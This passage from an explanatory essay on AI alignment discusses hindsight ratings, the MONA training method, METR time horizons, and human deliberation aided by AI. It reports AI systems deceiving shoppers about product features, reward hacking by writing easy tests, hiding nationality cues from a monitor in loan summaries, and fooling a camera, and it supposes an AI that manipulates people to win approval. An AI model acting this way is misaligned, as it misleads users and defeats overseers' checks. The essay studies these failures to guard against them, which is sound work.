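Companies also train on more than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts likely to elicit disempowering answers, they had the program pick the best of up to 32 replies. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the program had more replies to pick from. It neither strongly favored such answers, as the users' ratings might suggest it would, nor reliably rejected them.

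The study covers single conversations, so it cannot show what people thought months later. It cites two randomized trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to users' psychological or social well-being, although people in the Luettgau trial readily followed the AI's personal advice.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

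Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared immediate and later ratings directly. They point out that an immediate rating is partly a forecast. Someone who praises a shopping assistant before the television arrives is predicting that they will like the television, and the assistant can influence that prediction. If U measures how well the outcome serves the person, the two kinds of rating roughly track

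immediate: E[U | what the person believes after the conversation]

hindsight: E[U | what a separate model of the world predicts]

An AI can raise a person's expectations of how well things will go by giving better advice or by raising false hopes. If a model of the world predicts the outcome instead, and ignores how the AI promotes its advice, the AI can raise that prediction only by giving advice that leads to better outcomes. The model does not have to be accurate, because its errors do not depend on what the AI tells the person.

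To test this, the researchers trained small language models as shopping assistants. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The assistant could see every feature, but the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

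During training, another language model played the shoppers and rated the assistants. When it rated them immediately, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two of the three products had 8K screens, when none did. When the model instead rated the assistants after seeing a simulated outcome, both satisfaction and the true score rose.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, then rated the assistant again and decided whether to keep the product.

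| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before seeing the result, people liked the two assistants almost equally. A company that compared them by immediate ratings, as OpenAI did in its trial of GPT-4o, would have had no reason to reject the one that misled people. This is strong evidence that what people approve of in the moment can differ from what they endorse even a short time later.

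Hindsight worked well here because each shopper had a fixed requirement, and whether the product met it was a matter of fact. The assistant's false claim was like Fred's mistake about the boxes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight also works less well when the advice changes the person giving the rating. In the model of influenced preferences, for example, an AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he would look back on his conversion with approval.

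### Training an AI to look one step ahead

Rating outcomes also rewards an AI for any method that produces a good-looking outcome. Such methods include *reward hacking*, behavior that earns a high reward but that the designers would not want if they understood it. An AI might prepare the hack in one step and collect the reward several steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), that removes the incentive for such plans.

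Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it:

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

reward now + approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The AI has no reason to set up a trick that would work three steps later, unless the overseer already approves of the step that prepares it.

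In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and another for a program that passed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model earns 0.95 for either easy or thorough tests, and then earns 1.00 for the program if the tests were easy but only 0.70 if they were thorough. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favors easy tests by 1.95 to 1.65. MONA counts only the 0.95 when it trains the test-writing step, so it doesn't favor easy tests.

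The researchers compared the two methods on this task and two others.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Very easy tests, and programs that did badly on better tests | A lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Summaries with hidden hints about nationality | About the best decisions possible without using nationality |
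| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | One block placed in front of the camera, then both pushed into the hole | One block in the hole |

The loan task shows how hard such tricks can be to detect. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably but emphasized the thin margin of an English applicant with identical figures. It then based its decision on the tone of its summary, and the monitor rarely flagged it.

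MONA limits performance, because an AI trained this way will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans nobody can reliably check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks people could probably still catch.

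Because the AI optimizes only one step at a time, the method also relies on the overseer to judge which steps will lead to good outcomes. In the block-pushing task, the more random errors the researchers added to the overseer's foresight, the further ahead the AI had to optimize to do the task well. An AI advising Nadia about her kidney would need an overseer who could say whether calm or sympathy should guide her. If the overseer were just a user with a thumbs-up button, MONA would not prevent flattery, because the AI could earn approval by flattering the user in a single step.

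Farquhar and colleagues also found a problem with basing approval on outcomes. In a variation of the loan task, they let a fixed copy of the model complete the task and used the result as the approval. The hidden hints came back, because the copy responded to them too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer an overseer who judges a plan before seeing its result, whereas Liang and colleagues want people to see the result before judging. Seeing the result exposes a false promise about a television, but it can lead people to reward a hidden scheme that turns out well by the chosen measure. Judging in advance removes the reward for the scheme but leaves the overseer open to persuasion.

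### Many short tasks, one lasting effect

An overseer could judge every step correctly, as far as anyone could tell, and still miss their combined effect. Suppose that each conversation with an AI moves a person's opinion on a question by 0.02 points on a 100-point scale. If the direction is random, the typical shift after 1,000 conversations is about 0.6 points. If the AI always leans the same way, the shift is 20 points. Nobody reviewing a single conversation would notice a shift of 0.02 points. If millions of people use the same AI, it could move them all in the same direction.

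Real people may drift back between conversations, or stop listening, so the actual effect could be much smaller. Some evidence suggests that effects accumulate within a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that where Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, the problem usually grew as the conversation went on, with users building on each confirmation. Where people handed over moral judgments or decisions, the problem more often stayed at the same level. The researchers also argue that effects can accumulate through people's circumstances. Someone who ends a relationship on an AI's advice makes later choices in a situation that the advice helped create.

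The rate per conversation is a poor guide to how many people this affects. Suppose everyone has five conversations a day. If the 0.076% of conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs were spread randomly across users, about 75% of users would have at least one in a year. If these conversations occurred only among people who had them one time in ten, fewer than 1% of users would be affected, but each about 180 times a year. The second pattern would probably do more lasting harm, and researchers would have to follow the same people over time to tell which one is occurring.

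Some effects appear only when many people do the same thing. An applicant who has an AI polish a cover letter gains an advantage. Once every applicant does it, employers learn little from cover letters, and nobody has an advantage. Applicants could rate the help highly both before and after this change, so their ratings would not show that the letters had stopped being useful. Sharma and colleagues cite studies in which people who wrote or brainstormed with AI produced more similar work. They also suggest that teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. Employers and customers might each prefer the cheaper or faster work without anyone choosing the overall result.

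### How fast tasks are growing

Individual tasks are getting longer too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates a task by how long it would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. This horizon doesn't measure how far ahead an outcome lies. A programming task might take a person a week and an AI a few hours, and have no effect beyond the finished program.

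| When | Model | Length of task for a human expert |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About one work week |

The first two figures are from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The second figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported new results after METR added much longer tasks. The last figure comes from press coverage of that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models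 can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year, from one work week to ten.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But if METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans were off by as much as individual people's times differ, the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

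Ordinary work may also be harder for AI than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly have results that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It reports that, for tasks the models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research organization Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

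Even so, the trend matters for any method that relies on frequent review. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If someone gives an AI a week of work and checks only the result, the week becomes a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent tricks within it. The overseer could divide the week into smaller steps, but reviewing them takes time. If checking takes a tenth as long as a person would take to do the work, a one-week task needs about four hours of review and a ten-week task needs a full week. AI systems usually work several times faster than people, so they could easily produce work faster than anyone can review it.

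### Long tasks with limited aims

A task can take days and still be limited in scope. Suppose a company asks an AI to translate an old program into a new programming language. The job might involve thousands of decisions, but it ends when the new program behaves like the old one, which the company can test before switching over. The AI doesn't need a view about the company's future. A one-sentence answer to someone asking whether to leave their marriage takes seconds to write but may have much longer-lasting consequences.

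This is a good reply to anyone who infers long-range goals from long working hours, but it depends heavily on how good the check is. The model that wrote its own easy tests also had a bounded task with a measurable result. METR uses both software and people to search its test runs for reward hacks, even though its tasks have clear success criteria. The company translating its program would also need tests that the AI had not written or weakened.

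AI systems could do much useful research without having long-term goals. A team looking for a cure may be decades from success, but most of its work is smaller jobs that somebody can judge within days, such as running an experiment or finding an error in an analysis. An AI could do these jobs well without wanting anything beyond the current assignment, just as a technician can run an excellent experiment without caring who eventually finds the cure. The same could be true of AI safety research. People would decide how the jobs fit together, so the long-term goal would remain theirs.

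How much research can be divided this way is uncertain. Training an AI to do a task is hard when nobody can define success exactly or when success takes a long time to judge, as in deciding which questions to study next. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of such work. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A laboratory could therefore have AI systems run a thousand sound experiments a month and still need a few people to decide what to investigate next.

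## Leaving long-range questions to human deliberation

If AI systems do only bounded jobs, people still have to decide what those jobs are for, including what they want for the very long run. One strategy is to use limited AI to keep people safe and in control while they settle their long-range values by thinking and arguing in real time. An AI would then not have to predict how Ines will want to live at seventy, because it could ask her when she is seventy.

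The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call such a period for humanity as a whole the *long reflection*. People would first reduce the risk of destroying themselves to a very low level. They would then take as long as they needed to work out what is worth doing, and would put off anything irreversible until they had. This resembles Yudkowsky's "emergency first aid" for civilization, except that living people would choose the safeguards themselves, whereas under CEV the AI gives first aid because it predicts that extrapolated humanity would want it.

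### Gathering resources before choosing ends

Waiting is safe only if people still have the power to act when they have made up their minds. Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is that they can keep this power. Under this assumption, people helped by equally capable AI could do anything an AI with other goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, so they would keep roughly their initial share of influence. That influence must be flexible, like energy or knowledge, so that people can gather it now and decide later how to use it. The name comes from a proof about board games such as Hex, where an extra piece never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy.

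Suppose people control 90% of the world's resources and a rival AI controls 10%. If people copy the rival's investments, both holdings grow at the same rate and the shares stay the same. But suppose that keeping options open during reflection slows growth slightly, so that people's resources grow by 9% a year and the rival's by 10%. People would still hold 85% after 50 years, but only about 9% after 500. Even a small reduction in growth therefore matters a great deal if the reflection is long.

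People also cannot copy every strategy a rival might use. A rival that does not need a habitable planet can threaten to ruin this one, but people cannot threaten this convincingly because they need to live on it. People also have to protect their own judgment while they deliberate about what they want, whereas a rival that already knows its goal does not need to deliberate about it.

### Real and simulated deliberation

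The deliberation that Christiano, writing on Arbital, wanted AI to guide could be real, or simulated as in CEV. The two differ in several ways:

| | Real deliberation | Simulated deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can object along the way | Anyone taking part, and anyone watching | Only the modeled people, unless the AI shows its work |
| Whether errors show | Some do, because people live with early results and can turn back | A fault in the model can look like a discovery |
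| How long it takes | Days to generations | Possibly minutes |
| Whether the result binds anyone | Only if an institution adopts it | Yes, if the AI acts on it directly |

Speed is the main attraction of simulation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes how Americans took 20 years to revise their rules for allocating donated kidneys, which is longer than many people who need a kidney can wait. The old rules took into account time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain, and critics asked whether this was unfair to older people. Many rounds of public consultation led to a new formula that weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

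People who deliberated for a long time would probably spend much of it deciding how to deliberate, and would give themselves ways to back out of rules that worked badly. An AI simulating their deliberation would have to predict all those choices as well as the final vote. An AI that only supports a real deliberation does not need to predict the outcome.

Real deliberation has the opposite weakness on the last point in the table. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision-making* notes that most deliberative bodies so far have had no direct role in decisions. This limits the damage from their mistakes, but governments can also ignore their good advice. A long reflection would need some authority, at least enough to stop anyone from acting irreversibly before it ended.

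### What structured discussion does to disagreement

Nobody has run a long reflection, but political scientists have studied shorter deliberations. In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a random sample of the public and give them briefing materials that experts with opposing views have checked. The participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups and put questions to competing experts, then answer the original survey again in private. The organizers do not ask for a group decision, so participants feel less pressure to agree (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*).

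In September 2019, 523 registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend event called America in One Room, while a control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes on 26 of the 47 proposals. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of those 26. Republican answers on the strictest immigration proposals shifted by as much as 40 percentage points. The control group's answers hardly changed.

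The researchers then followed the participants. The next table gives their average views on these polarized proposals, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All five areas discussed | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

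In the first three rows, between 72% and 85% of the shift had disappeared by July 2020. The lasting effect on policy views seems to have been about zero, although the participants still voted differently from the control group. This fits the survey evidence that most adults' answers vary around settled views.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal does not matter for public consultation, because the useful judgment is the one people make while the arguments are fresh. That rule is reasonable for advising a government on a policy, but it is harder to apply to a reflection meant to settle a civilization's values, because the people living with the decision would soon stop agreeing with it. A long reflection would have to maintain good conditions for discussion throughout, and a weekend of deliberation in Dallas is little evidence that this is possible.

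When researchers separated the parts of a deliberative poll, participants who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. An AI that extrapolated people's values by giving each modeled person more facts, but left out their conversations, might therefore miss most of the change that real deliberation causes. This gives some support to the requirement in the 2004 version of CEV that people grow up farther together.

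### Adding an AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a process that combines real and simulated deliberation. British participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An AI system called the Habermas Machine drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used those predictions to hold a simulated election. The real members then ranked the best drafts and criticized the winner, and the machine revised it using their criticisms.

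Across three sets of groups with 1,692 participants in all, agreement rose by about eight percentage points. The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. An eight-point rise could come from only 4 people in 100 switching to the larger side. In one of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%.

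The criticisms increased the weight of minority views, which the simulated election had not done. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view a weight of 0.29. After people criticized the statements, the weight rose to 0.36, and participants preferred the revised version about two times in three. In a further test, groups ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions that a machine made without them. The predictions were good enough to produce popular statements, but people's actual objections improved those statements further.

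Talking alone with an AI has a somewhat different effect from talking with other people. For *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each had a short conversation with one of six AI models, and most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls. On average, their opinions moved in broadly the same directions as poll participants' opinions had. But the gap between Republicans and Democrats, which had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, did not narrow after the AI conversations. Participants may have heard good arguments from the models but missed the experience of hearing them from a political opponent.

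AI can also help a group use what its members already know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three made a hiring decision in which each member had different information about the candidates. With an AI that summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and questioned early agreement, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The AI did not know who the best candidate was. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 281 groups, also found that an AI facilitator led groups to share more information. But both tasks had a correct answer, so they are closer to Fred's choice of box than to a dispute about how people should live.

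### Different groups, different conclusions

The outcome of real deliberation can depend on early accidents, just as the outcome of a simulation can. Whoever speaks first may decide which proposal everyone else discusses, and a society that reflects for centuries will have many such accidents. Repeating the discussion with separate groups can show how much these accidents matter.

Tessler and colleagues did this on a small scale with a representative sample of 200 people, split into groups that all discussed the same nine questions. On five of the nine, they found some evidence that the groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. This comparison is better than none, but the groups all used the same mediator and came from the same country, so their agreement is weak evidence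 about where separate civilizations would end up.

A civilization cannot easily repeat its reflection, so it needs to be able to reverse its mistakes. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes several ways a civilization could lose that ability. It uses *lock-in* to mean an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. People who could edit their own minds might make themselves permanently certain of their religion. Parents or governments might design the next generation to share their values. Rulers who no longer aged could stay in power. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, with stored copies of the original AI used to check that its successors had not drifted.

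A ban on irreversible changes seems the obvious protection, but somebody would have to enforce it, possibly for centuries and against powerful opponents. The most dependable enforcer might be such an AI. Forethought warns that even an agreement on minimal moral norms could gradually lead to a much more thorough lock-in. The rules for the reflection would then have settled some of the questions people were supposed to reflect on.

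One objection is that the effects of nearly everything people do today will fade over thousands of years, as they usually have in the past. Forethought replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still comes to rest. Values have kept changing partly because people die and cannot fully control what their successors believe, and future technology could remove both causes. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from history alone that values will always change. How likely values are to become locked in is a matter of judgment, since most of the technologies do not yet exist. If the objection were right, decisions made today would do less lasting harm when they are bad and less lasting good when they are carefully considered.

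### Rivals and choices that cannot wait

Some groups may prefer to act while others reflect. Forethought describes how a government that could hold power for only ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. It calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the last. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the risk halves each period, the chance is about 81%, and it stays there however long the process continues.

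A rival could also gain a permanent lead without defeating anyone. *How to Make the Future Better* points out that a country or company with a temporary technological advantage could outgrow everyone else by claiming unowned resources elsewhere in the solar system, which might provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. To keep their share, others would have to claim resources too or agree on rules for dividing them. Either way, they would be making one of the largest decisions in history before they had finished thinking about it.

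Some decisions about new kinds of minds also can't wait for long deliberation. MacAskill told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. If companies create such beings before the deliberation is finished, somebody must decide whether they can own property, vote or refuse to be switched off. Postponing the question would leave them without rights by default, and giving them votes would change who takes part in the deliberation. An interim rule can be cautious and easy to revise, but someone still has to choose it using the values people have now.

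### Advisers who steer the discussion

People would almost certainly use AI during a long reflection, at least to summarize arguments and check facts. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide a real budget of $7,200 among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but most participants preferred having one. Many said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, although participants' turns were no more evenly distributed than before.

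The facilitators also affected where the money went. Groups with one type of facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without AI. The transcripts suggest this happened because the AI repeated members' proposals in its summaries, which could make an unusual suggestion sound like a serious option. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, nobody had instructed the AI to favor any charity, and the people it influenced were mostly pleased with it.

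Small influences can grow when an AI also learns from the people it advises. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Everyone keeps making new observations. The AI learns from people's opinions, giving each a weight λ₁, and people learn from the AI's summary, giving it a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting another's opinion as much as one's own. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. On each trip from people to the AI and back, the old evidence is multiplied by

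(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is below 1, the repetition fades and new observations lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, early opinions grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the number is 4.

The result depends heavily on how much the AI trusts each person's opinion as the group grows. As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to trust each opinion less when there are more of them. If the AI does the same and sets λ₁ to 1/(N − 1), the number equals λ₂, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Fact-checking and sources that do not depend on the AI also counteract lock-in. The model also concerns a question with a true answer, whereas for values there may be no stream of new observations that could correct the group.

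Evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of conversations on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models, and measured the variety of users' ideas about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. After each of three model updates, the trend turned downward, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the researchers followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures of variety showed a statistically significant fall. They call the evidence early-stage and recommend randomized trials.

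Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, proposes limiting the danger by using AI only to explore possibilities in ethical deliberation, while people remain responsible for justifying the norms they adopt. The charity experiment suggests that this division is hard to maintain, because an AI that only lists the options can change which one people choose.

### Knowing a fair discussion from an unfair one

An AI that supports human deliberation has to recognize when it is corrupting it. *Legitimate Deliberation*, a November 2025 essay presented as an alternative to CEV or a variation on it, makes this the central problem. It asks readers to imagine an AI that fully trusts its future opinions, which people will shape through feedback:

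belief now = expected belief after future feedback

If the AI predicts that people will conclude tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it shuts down today. This is useful as long as the feedback is sound. But suppose people would have a 20% chance of approving a plan after an honest discussion and a 95% chance after the AI manipulated them. An AI that trusts all feedback equally can plan to manipulate them and count their approval as evidence that the plan is good.

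The essay proposes that the AI trust only feedback it would receive through a *legitimate* process, and so give the 95% no weight. It lists dozens of possible marks of legitimacy, such as valid logic, a fair hearing for rival hypotheses, and whether the relevant people have had a chance to object. Real deliberation can give people that chance directly, while a simulation can only estimate who would have objected. According to the essay, legitimacy is probably as complex as human values, but the hope is that an AI with a roughly correct idea of it would help people improve the idea, as in Christiano's basin of corrigibility.

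A reader replied that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and that acting on different ones could lead to end points whose supporters would reject the others. A basin needs a single end point, and there may not be one. The reader advised continuing to make choices that seem legitimate at the time, while accepting that a slightly different method would have led to a different end point. Another reader thought legitimacy was part of the extrapolation in CEV. That seems largely right, because an AI that acts today on what people would conclude through a fair process is again predicting a deliberation that has not happened.

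Leaving the long-range questions to people removes some of what CEV requires of an AI. The AI does not have to forecast their final values, and Nadia can decide for herself how much her sympathy should count. But the AI still has to extrapolate enough to tell informing people from manipulating them, as Dai's question about control showed. It also has to act for those who cannot take part, such as infants and people not yet born. And if a rival forces a decision before the discussion is over, people may have to rely on a prediction of how it would have ended.
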